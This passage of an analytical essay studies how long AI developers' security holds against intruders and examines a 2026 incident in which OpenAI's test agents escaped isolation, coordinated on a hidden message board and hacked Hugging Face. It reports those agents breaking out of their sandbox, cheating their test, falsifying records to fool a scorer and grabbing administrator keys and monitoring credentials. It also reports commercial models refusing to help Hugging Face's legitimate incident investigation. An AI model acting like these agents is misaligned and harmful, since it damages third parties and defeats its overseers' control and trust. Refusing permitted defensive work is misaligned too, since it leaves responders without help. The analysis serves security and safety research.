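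On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had postponed training its next frontier model from November to January, partly to protect the weights better. He said that no incident had prompted the delay. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company has built highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models, is moving more than 100 additional employees to safety and security projects, and has fixed over 18,000 security issues in its own systems. In AI 2027, the US government adds security requirements to its contract with OpenBrain before the theft, but too late to prevent it. The government sends military and intelligence staff to join the company's security team only after the theft.

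Fixing 18,000 issues must have made some attacks harder. The added delay is hard to estimate because an attacker needs only one route and nobody knows how many issues remain.

### Deadlines in frameworks and laws

Developers' safety frameworks also tend to describe security by the type of attacker. The blogger thezvi notes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the framework behind ASL-3, recommends SL4 to the whole industry, along with protection against insiders, including the chief executive. That is a demanding goal, but anyone testing it would still have to decide how many hours the controls should last.

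The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, asks developers to specify which attackers their security should stop. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, requires large developers to publish how they protect unreleased weights. As adopted in 2025, neither sets a minimum time for controls to hold against an attack.

The code gives developers five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, and the Californian law generally gives them 15 days to report a critical safety incident. Anthropic has also proposed a 15-day deadline for a federal rule, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. A developer whose weights were stolen in two hours could report the theft two weeks later and still meet a 15-day deadline.

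A rule about holding time is possible in principle, since American rules for rooms that contain secret intelligence already specify how many minutes walls must resist a break-in and how quickly guards must respond. For an AI developer, the rule might require its own staff to stop testers who start with one employee's account before the testers can remove the model weights. The result would apply only to those testers and that version of the system, but it would measure whether the controls hold long enough for staff to respond.

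### A standard for 2028 or 2029

The SL5 draft comes from a task force that began work in March 2025. Its technical group has about 100 people, including security engineers from frontier AI developers. Thiergart and colleagues want developers to have the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to be able to activate it within six months of deciding to. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* gives the activation time as three to six months.

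Those six months come after years of preparation, because a developer would already need suitable buildings, and chips with security features that manufacturers take years to develop. The first draft, from March 2026, therefore concentrates on whatever takes longest to arrange. It adds requirements to a standard American catalogue of security controls and leaves many ordinary measures for later versions.

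Some of the requirements would change how researchers work. Nobody could write and run code interactively on the machines that hold the weights, because all code there would first have to be tested and digitally signed. Data from outside would stay in an isolated area until it passed a check for hidden attacks. Links between sites would need two encryption devices from different suppliers, so that a flaw in one product wouldn't expose the traffic.

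The task force plans to do the slow parts before the six months start. This may explain why it is more hopeful than the people in the 2024 poll, most of whom doubted that even $100 billion could bring a frontier project to SL5 in six months.

Even so, six months is about 4,400 hours, more than 2,000 times as long as the active part of the theft in AI 2027. A developer can't reach SL5 in response to an attack, or to a warning a few weeks earlier. It has to commit to SL5 at least six months before it has a model that a state would treat as a top-priority target, when the model is still only a plan and the drawbacks of tighter security are already obvious.

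The schedule may also be too slow. Thiergart and colleagues designed SL5 mainly for a company that is close to automating its own AI research. The Institute for Security and Technology thinks that, on the current path, AI will probably reach that point before anyone reaches SL5.

### Whether anyone can keep a state out

Some of the experts RAND interviewed thought no system could ever be a significant hurdle to an OC5 operation. There are good reasons for this view. A state can spend years looking for flaws, recruit employees and tamper with equipment before it reaches the developer, and the developer has to keep a usable copy of the weights to run the model. RAND wrote in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible, and that standard products couldn't protect an internet-connected system from a determined and capable state.

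A separate objection concerns the speed of development. Rosen told the Financial Times that better security would mean isolating systems, tightening supply chains and letting fewer employees see sensitive information, all of which could slow development. Thiergart and colleagues admit that their limits on moving data between sites might make it infeasible to train one model across several sites. A company that accepts such limits may fall behind if its competitors don't. This is presumably why Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, said that AI companies should "be required to do a lot more", as quoted in Free Press Journal.

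At the other extreme, some of the experts thought that the SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker. That seems hard to defend now that Anthropic, which has many of those measures in place, counts advanced state attacks among those it cannot stop. A more moderate case for optimism is that SL5 mostly needs engineering and money. RAND left out any measure that required new research or might prove infeasible. The post *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* estimates that SL5 could take five years of research and development, but calls the problem tractable if companies and governments work on it together.

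Dean is also more optimistic than his theft scenario suggests. He predicted that OpenBrain would reach level 5 by December 2027, and tentatively expected defenders to have the advantage from 2028, as AI systems found and fixed flaws faster than attackers could use them. Anthropic's 18,000 fixes fit that prediction, though its August warning that attackers are gaining faster than defenders does not, at least for now.

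The two sides are partly arguing about different questions, whether a developer can keep spies out and whether it can stop them from taking the model's weights. Keeping every spy out of a company with thousands of employees looks unrealistic, and one spy may be enough to steal research secrets. But stealing the weights requires moving terabytes of data out of the building, so the developer can still prevent the theft after an intruder gets in if its staff notice the transfer and cut the connection before the copy is complete.

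## How fast intrusions move in tests and in ordinary companies

Several companies that investigate break-ins reconstruct how long real intruders took and publish the results every year. CrowdStrike's *2026 Global Threat Report* (2026) measures how quickly criminals spread from the first machine they enter. Unit 42's *Global Incident Response Report 2026* (2026), from the investigators at the security company Palo Alto Networks, measures how soon intruders steal data. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026), from a Google subsidiary, measures how long intruders go unnoticed. The telecoms company Verizon tracks how attackers get in and how long their targets take to fix flaws. These companies investigate different cases and start timing at different moments, so adding their figures together wouldn't give the length of a typical attack.

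### From a new flaw to an attack

When a software company announces a flaw, it usually releases a patch, an update that removes the flaw. Unit 42 found that attackers start scanning for affected machines within 15 minutes of the announcement. Scanning only finds possible targets, so this doesn't show how soon anyone breaks in.

The *2026 Threat Hunting Report* (CrowdStrike, 2026) measures how soon exploitation follows the publication of working exploit code. Between January and June 2026, 88% of the exploitation that CrowdStrike observed of flaws with published exploits came within 48 hours. The calculation leaves out flaws that nobody attacked, so it doesn't show that attackers exploit 88% of flaws within two days. Much of the early activity is also people testing the code. After a researcher published an exploit for a Linux flaw in April 2026, about 94% of the events that CrowdStrike saw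 in the first day related to testing, but it also found activity by a group linked to Belarus just over 20 hours after the announcement.

Some attackers know about the flaw before the announcement. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) estimates that the mean time to exploit a flaw in 2025 was −7 days, counted from the release of the patch. The mean was 63 days in 2018 and −1 day in 2024, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. The mean can be negative only because it includes zero-days, which are flaws that attackers use before a patch exists.

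A few extreme cases can greatly shift such a mean. If attackers first used one flaw 97 days before its patch and nine others three days after theirs, the mean would also be −7 days. Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues (2026) counted 100 zero-days in use in 2023, 78 in 2024 and 90 in 2025, so zero-days haven't become steadily more common.

Most organisations patch much more slowly than attackers move. In Verizon's data for 2025, the median time to patch a flaw fully was 43 days, up from 32 the year before, SecurityWeek reports. Organisations fully fixed only 26% of the flaws on the American government's list of flaws that attackers are known to exploit. Verizon examined more than 31,000 incidents, including over 22,000 confirmed breaches, according to ThaiCERT's *Verizon DBIR Report Reveals AI Assisted Exploitation and Cyberattacks* (2026).

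Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) says that exploited flaws have overtaken stolen logins as the most common way for attackers to get in, for the first time in the report's 19 years. Verizon's researchers blame slow patching more than AI, according to CPO Magazine's *Verizon 2026 DBIR*.

Time spent preparing an exploit doesn't count towards the timing condition, but fast patching makes it less likely that the attacker has one ready on the day of the attack. An AI developer that patched everything within two days would avoid many attacks but would still be exposed to zero-days.

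### Inside the network

| Stage | Clock starts | Clock stops | Result for 2025 | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lateral movement (CrowdStrike) | Intruder gets in | Intruder reaches a second system | Average 29 minutes; record 27 seconds | Criminal groups only; number not stated |
| Data theft (Unit 42) | Intruder gets in | Intruder steals data, as investigators later confirm | Median two days; fastest quarter within 72 minutes | Drawn from over 750 cases, not all of which involved theft |
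| Time unnoticed (Mandiant) | Intruder gets in | The victim finds out, sometimes from the attacker | Median 14 days | Number not stated; over 500,000 hours of investigations |

CrowdStrike (2026) describes the 29 minutes as a 65% increase in speed, which implies an average of about 48 minutes in 2024. It gives no measure of spread, which a defender needs because many intrusions could be much faster than the average. If nine intruders took five minutes each and a tenth took 245, the average would still be 29 minutes, but a security team that responded in 20 minutes would be too slow to stop nine of the ten.

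In some attacks, one criminal group breaks in and passes its access to another. Mandiant found that the median time between the break-in and this hand-off fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. Help Net Security explains that the first group now often installs the second group's software as part of the break-in. Hand-offs occurred in only 9% of Mandiant's investigations, and in one hand-off the second group did nothing by hand for about 70 minutes. The 22 seconds measure how quickly access is passed on, not how fast anyone moves through a network. Still, a security team can't safely leave a minor alert until the next morning, because a second group may already have access.

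According to Palo Alto Networks' *2026 Unit 42 Global Incident Response Report* (2026), the fastest quarter of data theft cases took less than 72 minutes in 2025, down from 285 minutes in 2024. The report describes 72 minutes as the time attackers needed "in the fastest cases", but some were much quicker.

The fourfold change reflects only a small rise in the share of fast thefts. The share that took less than an hour rose from 19% in 2024 to 22%. The share within 72 minutes rose to 25%, an increase of at most six percentage points, because it was already at least 19% in 2024. The typical theft still took two days.

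The quickest cases took a few minutes. CrowdStrike's February report describes an intrusion in which attackers began taking data within four minutes of entry. In a case from its August report, a group called Snarky Spider went from taking over an account to stealing data in under five minutes. SiliconANGLE's *CrowdStrike finds AI systems under direct attack as exploit windows shrink* (2026) explains that this group phones employees and steers them to fake login pages, then takes data from the online business applications those logins open. An attacker using this method doesn't need to move between machines, so barriers between them add no delay.

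### How long intruders stay unnoticed

In 2015, intruders spent a median of 146 days in a network before the victim found out, according to SecurityWeek's *M-Trends 2026*. The median was 11 days in 2024 and 14 in 2025. Victims who found the intruder themselves took about nine days, and those who heard from an outsider took 25.

Better detection is only one possible reason for the long-term fall. In 44% of Mandiant's ransomware cases, in which criminals lock a victim's files and demand money, the victim learned of the intrusion from the attackers. The measured time in those cases ends when the attackers have finished and want to be paid, so it gets shorter if attackers work faster, even if defenders are no better at detecting them.

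Spies have no reason to announce themselves, and the intrusions in Mandiant's espionage cases went undetected for a median of 122 days. Intrusions that used the stealthy malware Brickstorm lasted 393 days on average. Many companies keep logs for only 90 days, so by the time they discover such an intruder, they no longer have the records of how it got in.

The medians give a rough idea of how an ordinary company does against the timing condition. The typical thief in Unit 42's cases took two days to steal data, while the typical victim in Mandiant's cases took nine days to notice an intruder without outside help. The figures come from different sets of cases, but the gap is large, and the nine days don't include time to respond.

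### AI attackers on a simulated network

The UK government's AI Security Institute tests AI models on a simulated company network called "The Last Ones". An attacker has to complete 32 steps to take over the whole network, which the institute estimates would take a human around 20 hours, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test*.

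In spring 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the test, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It averaged 22 steps across all ten attempts and about 18 in the seven that failed. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. MindStudio's *Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5 Pass the 'Last Ones' Cyberattack Benchmark* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished in two of ten attempts. With so few attempts, the difference between two successes and three could easily be chance. AI companies have released stronger models since, so these results probably understate what the newest ones can do.

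The rise from 16 steps to 22 is clear progress, but it doesn't convert into a trend in hours, because some steps take a human much longer than others.

An attacker could also run many copies. If each copy has a 30% chance of success, independently of the others, at least one of ten will succeed about 97% of the time. All of Mythos Preview's attempts were against the same network, so its failures can't be due to some networks having no way in. Running more copies should therefore help, at least while nobody is monitoring the network.

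The simulated network has no active defenders to investigate alerts, close stolen accounts or disconnect machines, so an agent can keep going however many alerts it triggers. In a defended network, the seven clumsy copies might alert defenders to the three good ones. The institute concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" once somebody has gained access.

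The published results also don't show how fast the models worked. The institute plots the number of steps completed against the amount of text the model processed, up to 100 million tokens (short pieces of text) per attempt. The 20 hours is an estimate of how long humans would take, so it can't be used as the time an AI attacker would be delayed. It would be much more informative to run the same test with a security team on duty and record how far each agent got before the team stopped it.

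### Break-ins that AI agents carried out

On 20 November 2026, David Kennedy, a former hacker for the US National Security Agency who founded the security company TrustedSec, told CNN about a break-in in which more than 30 types of AI agent probed a company's systems at the same time (Freedom Bunker, *Ex-NSA Hacker Says AI 'Agent Swarm' Gutted A Company In 14 Minutes*, 2026). The agents logged in with valid usernames and passwords and got around the second login check through a flaw in the company's application. They then stole a substantial amount of data and encrypted the company's files.

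The whole sequence, including the theft and the encryption, took 14 minutes. The company noticed about four and a half hours later, and only because its system produced errors, restarted and caused an outage. Even a company that noticed after ten minutes would have had only four minutes to respond before the attack finished.

Kennedy is the only source for these details. He hasn't named the victim, and he was speaking on the day the victim first called him, so he may revise some of them. IBTimes UK's *'Living on Borrowed Time'* reports that the exact flaw and the full extent of the theft aren't public. The 14 minutes don't include the time somebody took to steal the passwords. TrustedSec wasn't monitoring this customer around the clock, so the case shows how fast the agents were but not how they would do against a team that was watching.

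Unit 42 investigated a slower case in more depth. A criminal used AI agents to break into a company's network for a ransomware attack, with different agents attacking different layers of its defences. The agents used more than 50 known techniques in under ten hours. Unit 42 estimates that several coordinated teams of human testers would have needed around two weeks. That is about 34 times as long in calendar time, but only about eight times as long if the teams worked eight-hour weekdays. Much of the agents' advantage may therefore come from working around the clock. The investigators know which kinds of AI tool the attacker used because the attacker disclosed this during the ransom negotiations.

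In one case, attackers stole a database less than an hour after compromising the first machine, using logins and keys they found along the way, a director at the security company Sysdig told Security Magazine.

Google's investigators studied a break-in from the second quarter of 2026 in which AI harvested thousands of logins in under six hours. IBTimes UK's *Google Confirms AI Ran Cyberattack With Almost No Human Intervention* reports that a person had written the instructions, and that Google hadn't yet seen a fully autonomous attack on real targets. Unit 42 calls its own case autonomous, although a human started that one too. For the timing condition, whether the agents have to wait for a person during the attack matters more than whether the attack is called autonomous.

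MalwareTech's *Machine Speed is a lie* (2026) objects that none of this speed is new. In 1988 the Morris worm, a program that copied itself from machine to machine, infected 10% of the internet in under 24 hours. In 2003 another worm, SQL Slammer, reached almost every vulnerable system in under ten minutes, with no AI involved.

The objection is right about raw speed, since Slammer was faster than Kennedy's agents. But a worm like Slammer exploits one fixed flaw, so a network without that flaw is safe from it. The agents in Unit 42's case had to work out what to do in a particular company's network, which used to take skilled people days. MalwareTech recommends defences that would stop even the fastest attack, and says that none of them need AI. That advice still seems sound, because a barrier that works without anyone reacting is equally useful against a worm and an agent.

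### Why the figures may mislead

The companies that publish these reports also sell protection against fast attacks. Palo Alto Networks follows its 72-minute figure with advice to use AI to contain threats "at machine speed". This gives the company a reason to lead with the fastest quarter of cases rather than the two-day median, though it doesn't make the figure wrong. Unit 42 says that it emphasised cases that reveal emerging trends, and that its clients may increasingly be larger organisations with more mature security. Every case was also serious enough that the client called for help.

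Reports of intrusion times mostly leave out failed attacks, which makes attackers look faster than they are. Suppose a theft would take ten hours on average if nobody interfered, with times that follow an exponential distribution, and the defender always stops the intruder after one hour. About 9.5% of thefts would succeed, and a report that counted only those would show an average time of about 30 minutes. If the defender responded sooner, the reported average would be even shorter.

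Measures of how long intruders stay unnoticed have the opposite problem, because they leave out intruders nobody has found yet, who are likely to be the stealthiest.

Comparisons between years are also shaky. SiliconANGLE reports that CrowdStrike's *Threat Hunting Report* used to count only intrusions with a human at the keyboard, but now includes automated attacks. Comparisons between security companies have similar problems. Unit 42 attributes 65% of entries to stolen logins, deceived employees and other abuses of identity, and 22% to software flaws. Mandiant found stolen logins in 9% of its cases and exploited flaws in 32%. The two companies' clients and categories clearly differ, which is probably why their times differ too.

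The reports also differ on the role of AI. Unit 42 attributes the faster thefts of 2025 to AI, while Mandiant didn't consider 2025 a year in which breaches resulted directly from AI. Both agree that most intrusions succeed through ordinary failures. Unit 42 found preventable gaps in over 90% of its cases, and 99% of the 680,000 cloud accounts and services it examined had more permissions than they needed. Kennedy's case and Unit 42's ten-hour case are better evidence about AI than any of the 2025 averages, but they are single cases that investigators chose to publicise.

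### What carries over to an AI developer

A developer's sales, personnel and office systems are much like any other company's, so intrusions probably move through them about as fast as they do elsewhere. TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours* reports that a startup's AI agents got into such systems at Anthropic in under 12 hours, but did not reach the model weights.

The lateral-movement figure is much less useful for estimating how long an intruder would take to reach the weights. CrowdStrike measures the time to reach a second system, which could be another employee's laptop. Someone after the weights may have to cross several network zones and get a second person's approval, and none of the reports measure how long that takes. A developer that has closed the usual security gaps should delay an intruder for longer than 29 minutes, though nobody has published how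 much longer.

Unit 42's theft figure applies better to research secrets than to weights, because it measures the time until an intruder has stolen any amount of data. A few pages describing a new training method would count. A thief who starts copying the weights after 72 minutes may need much longer to finish. A developer that needs 100 minutes to detect and stop an attack would have been too late for at least a quarter of the thefts in Unit 42's data. In attacks that fast, it might still stop the thief before all the weights were copied, but the research secrets would probably already be stolen.

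The fastest times come mostly from criminals, who want to be paid before anyone stops them. The spies in Mandiant's espionage cases stayed a long time because they prefer to go unnoticed, not because they can't move fast. When a software flaw became public in December 2025, two groups linked to China were attacking within 24 hours. A state that had prepared for months and no longer minded being noticed could presumably move at least as fast as a ransomware gang.

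An AI developer may be worse placed than an ordinary company to detect an attack. Many ransomware victims find out because the attackers tell them or because their systems stop working. Someone who copies model weights leaves the originals in place and has no reason to send a ransom note, so the developer may not find out for months if its own monitoring misses the theft.

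## How long AI companies' defences held in 2026

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing broke into parts of OpenAI's own research network and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Both companies later published timelines in which many events are timed to the minute. These timelines are the most detailed public evidence of how long an AI company's controls delayed an attacker and how long its staff took to respond.

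The test was ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can write working exploits. OpenAI says in its August 2026 technical report that the models ran as agents in isolated environments, with some safeguards turned off so the results would show their full abilities. Some of the agents got past the isolation, reached the internet and searched for anything that would help them pass the test.

Many of the agents may have been unable to pass without cheating. The test has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model has ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other were among those 198.

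### Twelve hundred agents on one message board

OpenAI meant the agents to work separately, but they found a way to leave each other messages. Staff from METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety research organisations, carried out an outside review. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) counted roughly 1,200 agents on this improvised message board between 8 and 13 July. The agents sent over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

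The agents also organised themselves. While active, one agent handed out about 10% of all the assignments on the board, and other agents passed parts of their assignments on to others. Wijk and colleagues picked 30 agents at random and found that nine had received work that traced back to that coordinator.

Agents could share useful logins with each other, so a barrier delayed the whole group only until the first agent got past it. On 10 July, one agent found 14 working Hugging Face user credentials exposed in a public dataset and posted them on the board.

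### Hugging Face's clock

The times below come from OpenAI, except those for administrator control and the last action, which come from noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a summary of Hugging Face's report. A cluster is a group of machines that a company manages together.

| Time (UTC) | Event | Hours since entry |
|---|---|---|
| Saturday 11 July, 04:38 | Agents obtain internal information from a Hugging Face machine | 0 |
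| Saturday, 16:07 | Agents run their first command on a Hugging Face machine | 11.5 |
| Saturday, 22:43 | Agents gain administrator control of several clusters | 18.1 |
| Sunday 12 July, 17:28 | A 731-megabyte private dataset reaches OpenAI's test environment | 36.8 |
| Monday 13 July, 00:50 | Agents download private source code | 44.2 |
| Monday, 14:14 | Last recovered action, after Hugging Face cut network access | 57.6 |

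*A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face* quotes Hugging Face's figure of roughly two and a half days for the agents' time inside its infrastructure, which matches the 57.6 hours. Some accounts give four and a half days because they count from 9 July, when the agents were still setting up on another company's machines.

OpenAI writes that the agents went from running code on one machine to controlling several clusters in under 13 hours, but the times in the table give 6.6 hours. OpenAI says the agents gained administrator access at around midnight, and it seems to count further steps they took early on Sunday, so the two figures probably have different end points.

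Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 of the agents' actions. Roughly 4,900 date from 9 and 10 July, before the agents got in, and 7,677 date from 11 July, an average of one every 11 seconds. Even at that rate, the agents took eleven and a half hours to get from the first leaked information to the first command. They used what they found much faster. The first leak came three minutes after they uploaded the file that caused it, and the stolen credentials were on the message board 26 minutes later.

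Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on Thursday 16 July, dates the detection to "earlier this week", which means Monday at the earliest. Detection therefore took between 43 and 58 hours, and the response took at most 14. Together they took about 57.6 hours.

Several of Hugging Face's security systems produced signals during those hours, according to noze, but nobody raised their priority, so staff didn't see them as parts of one attack. The security training organisation SANS adds that the early probes were each too minor to be escalated. Tech Trenches' *The Guardrail Is Now Part of the Attack* differs slightly, reporting that an AI system did connect the signals but failed to alert the on-call team. Either way, detection in Aragon's sense was incomplete, because no person had yet judged the alarm to be real.

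Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week. If an alert had reached a responder that quickly when the agents ran their first command on Saturday afternoon, the company would have had about six and a half hours to keep them from gaining control of its clusters. It would also have needed to cancel the credentials leaked that morning, since the agents could have used them again after losing their connection.

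Tech Trenches dates the containment to 16 July, while noze and Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, both say Hugging Face cut access on 13 July. Tech Trenches may have mistaken the announcement date for the containment date. If 16 July were correct, the response would look considerably worse.

### An investigation that commercial models refused to help with

To find out which stolen credentials to cancel, Hugging Face had to go through more than 17,000 recorded events. It used AI agents to rebuild the timeline, list the credentials involved and separate real damage from decoys. The company estimates that this took hours instead of the usual days. Tech Trenches writes that the reconstruction took four days, but that may include work that Hugging Face doesn't count as log analysis.

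Hugging Face first tried leading commercial models, which noze names as Claude Opus and Fable. Their safeguards blocked the requests, which had to include real attack commands, because they couldn't distinguish the investigators from attackers. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese model with downloadable weights, and ran it on its own computers. This also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from leaving the company.

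Neither company has published how many hours were lost to the refusals. Hugging Face's business is hosting models, so it could set up a replacement unusually quickly. A company without spare AI chips and people who know how to use them might have lost days.

The quality of the analysis mattered as well as its speed. A simple scan of the logs found only a quarter of the secrets the agents had collected, because the agents had encoded their traffic. If Hugging Face had cancelled only the secrets found by that scan, the agents could have used the rest to get back in.

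Agents at OpenAI also altered some of their own records because they believed an automated scorer would read them. Wijk and colleagues found small falsified passages in roughly 7% of the transcripts they checked. OpenAI says none of the attempts it saw affected the logs its monitors use. The agents were mostly trying to fool the scorer rather than human investigators, so an intruder hiding from the security team would probably have tampered with different records.

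### The alert of 27 June

OpenAI had several chances to detect the problem before its agents reached Hugging Face. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 26 June, agents in an ExploitGym run gained administrator control of a shared service that supplied software packages to the test environments.

A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day. Staff traced the activity to ExploitGym and saw that agents were using the package service to exchange messages and reach other parts of the network. The on-call team then advised that there was no need to stop the run.

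OpenAI doesn't explain the decision in its report. A likely reason is that a hacking test is supposed to look like hacking, so staff had an innocent explanation for almost anything the monitoring tool found. The alert came within about 28 hours of the takeover, whereas a typical company in Mandiant's data takes nine days to find an intruder by itself. OpenAI gained nothing from this speed because nobody acted on the alert.

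The agents kept control for another week and generated so much activity that the service went down late on 4 July. OpenAI opened a security incident at 19:50 the next day, nearly nine days after the takeover. It then took the service offline, cancelled the agents' credentials and had a rebuilt version running about five and a half hours after opening the incident. The technical report dates the cancellation to 5 July, but Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, dates it to 4 July, based on a talk OpenAI gave in August.

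Once OpenAI treated the activity as an attack, it responded quickly. But the leaders in charge of incident response still didn't know about the message board, even though their on-call staff had come across it on 27 June.

Stopping the run in June would have ended the first takeover a week earlier, but it might not have protected Hugging Face, because the agents got out in July through a different flaw. When OpenAI restarted its hacking tests on 7 July, the repaired barrier held for about a day. Agents had reached the internet again by 00:06 on 8 July.

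### The alert of 19 July

OpenAI's next alert came at 12:03 on Sunday 19 July, eleven and a half days after the agents regained internet access and almost six days after the attack on Hugging Face ended. The alert concerned new activity inside OpenAI's network, and at first staff had no reason to connect it with Hugging Face.

By 03:06 on 13 July, agents had prepared a second attack on the package service, but they held it back while they waited for a signal from other agents. They carried it out more than five hours later and stole a key that let them create administrator logins, and nobody at OpenAI noticed. This gave a head start to agents running on a different model in a separate test on 19 July, which found the key material the earlier agents had left behind and used it to become administrators.

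| Time on 19–20 July (UTC) | Event | Time since the alert |
|---|---|---|
| 12:03 | Monitoring tool raises an alert | 0 |
| 14:43 | Agents begin reading 956 stored secrets | 2 h 40 min |
| 15:59 | Agents take full control of an underlying machine | 3 h 56 min |
| 16:48 | Agents create a new administrator account | 4 h 45 min |
| 17:34 | Agents solve the task that the test had set them | 5 h 31 min |
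| 17:37 | Staff begin stopping the tests | 5 h 34 min |
| 00:55 | Staff delete the new administrator account | 12 h 52 min |

The 956 secrets included credentials for the sensors of the monitoring tool that had raised the alert. To protect the secrets, OpenAI would have had to respond more than twice as fast. It began stopping the tests three minutes after the agents had finished their task.

The agents could keep working until staff stopped the tests, so the shortest reasonable estimate of the response time is 5 hours and 34 minutes. In the first hours of 20 July, staff removed 22 administrator accounts that the models had created, and disabled 311 storage areas that the models had used for messages. OpenAI reported on 23 July that it had shut down everything running on that family of models, but on 29 July it found one more version still in use. The response took ten days if it ended only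 when that version stopped.

OpenAI has since set a much shorter limit. Its new monitoring should notify staff within 30 minutes of finding worrying activity, and staff should pause the activity unless they can show within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. A one-hour response on 19 July would have come an hour and forty minutes before the agents reached the secrets. The rule's effect on 27 June is less clear, because staff had correctly worked out what the agents were doing that day. The result would have depended on whether they counted real hacking by a model in a hacking test as a false alarm.

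OpenAI also says its current system for monitoring models' written reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. That would have been early enough under almost any response plan. But the company made this judgement after studying the attack in detail, and the next attack may look different.

### How OpenAI found out

On 17 July, the day after Hugging Face announced the breach, OpenAI contacted it as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected (Willison dates this contact to the 16th). Three days later, OpenAI's investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on a third company's service. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face again, and Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of those credentials because its attacker had taken them. Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI server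 during its own investigation.

Reuters gave a different account, relayed in Patrowl's *AI Agent Incident OpenAI x Hugging Face* (2026). It reported that OpenAI's security team linked the breach to OpenAI's models on 16 July, when the team read Hugging Face's announcement. OpenAI replied that the Reuters report contained several inaccuracies but didn't specify them. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that OpenAI admitted responsibility on 21 July, five days after Hugging Face's disclosure.

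Hugging Face had therefore stopped the attack a week before either company knew who was behind it. Not knowing the attacker's identity doesn't matter much for the timing condition, because defenders can cut a connection without knowing who is at the other end. It mattered more for OpenAI, which could have shut down the agents at their source.

### Applying the timing condition

This table applies the timing condition to both companies, in hours. Hugging Face's hours are counted from the first leak on 11 July, and OpenAI's from 8 July, when its agents reached the internet.

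| What the defender needed to prevent | Delay | Detection + response | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face: administrator control of its clusters | 18.1 | 57.6 | −39.5 |
| Hugging Face: theft of the 731-megabyte dataset | 36.8 at most | 57.6 | −20.8 or worse |
| Hugging Face: theft of source code | 44.2 | 57.6 | −13.4 |
| OpenAI: its agents breaking into Hugging Face | 76.5 | 276 + 5.6 = 281.6 | −205 |

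Both companies failed the condition in every row, mostly because they were slow to detect the attack. Even with an instant response, OpenAI would have been more than eight days too late to stop the break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI's figure of 276 hours also understates how slow its detection was, because the alert that ended that period was for something else. If the agents had gone quiet after 13 July, OpenAI might have learned about the attack only from Hugging Face.

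The delays were longer than the shortest reported at ordinary companies, where some thieves took data within five minutes. More than three days passed between the agents' return to the internet and the first leak at Hugging Face. A team that noticed their return within a day and responded within a few hours would have prevented all the leaks there.

Hugging Face concluded that the weaknesses were ordinary and that a skilled person could also have found them. The agents stood out for how many paths they could test and how fast they replaced the ones that failed, according to a passage quoted by Willison (2026), in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*. noze points to an account that had far too many permissions because of an old configuration mistake. The account gave the agents control of several clusters at once, so the barriers between them added almost no delay.

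### Why guarded weights could hold for longer or shorter

The agents were trying to pass a test, not carrying out a planned state attack on guarded model weights. OpenAI thinks they were mainly looking for solutions, while Wijk and colleagues think they were mostly trying to learn how the scorer worked. The largest file listed in OpenAI's timeline was 731 megabytes, and the weights of a frontier model are thousands of times larger. The research network was also more open than a system that holds weights should be, because agents needed access to software packages and, for some tests, web pages.

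A state might have done much more damage in the same time. Tech Trenches describes how the agents tested destructive commands at Hugging Face in a mode that changes nothing, and so learned what they could have destroyed. An attacker who wanted to wreck those systems could have started on Saturday night. Hugging Face's models and published software were unharmed largely because the agents weren't trying to change them.

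Hugging Face also faced an attack that was already slowing, whereas a determined attacker would have kept the agents running. Many of the agents' runs ended early on 12 July, for reasons Wijk and colleagues couldn't establish. The number of actions halved that day and fell by another 70% the next.

The agents also started from different positions. At OpenAI, they were already inside the network and had a valid login for the package service, which made them more like insiders. At Hugging Face, they started outside, with credentials that users had left exposed. OpenAI's longer delay therefore doesn't show that its barriers were stronger.

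The reduced safeguards make the attack a poor guide to how OpenAI's products behave. In later experiments, OpenAI found that its models' tendency to attack infrastructure during the test could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with its products' instructions and software. The main model was also an unusually persistent research prototype that OpenAI never planned to release. But the safeguards affect whether a model starts an attack, which doesn't change how long a defender takes to detect it. A criminal or a state would choose a model without safeguards anyway.

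Outsiders have checked only part of the evidence. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked the outside reviewers to examine only the period from 7 to 13 July. Wijk and colleagues add that OpenAI's own investigation was outside their scope. The evidence for the decision of 27 June and the response of 19 July therefore comes only from OpenAI, although the company had little reason to invent details that make it look slow.

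Other companies' tests have led to similar break-ins. According to Tech Trenches, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own test runs and found three in which a model had reached the open internet and compromised real organisations. Two of those organisations hadn't noticed. If a victim never notices an attack, a barrier meets the timing condition only if the attacker can never get past it.

### Hacktron and Fireworks

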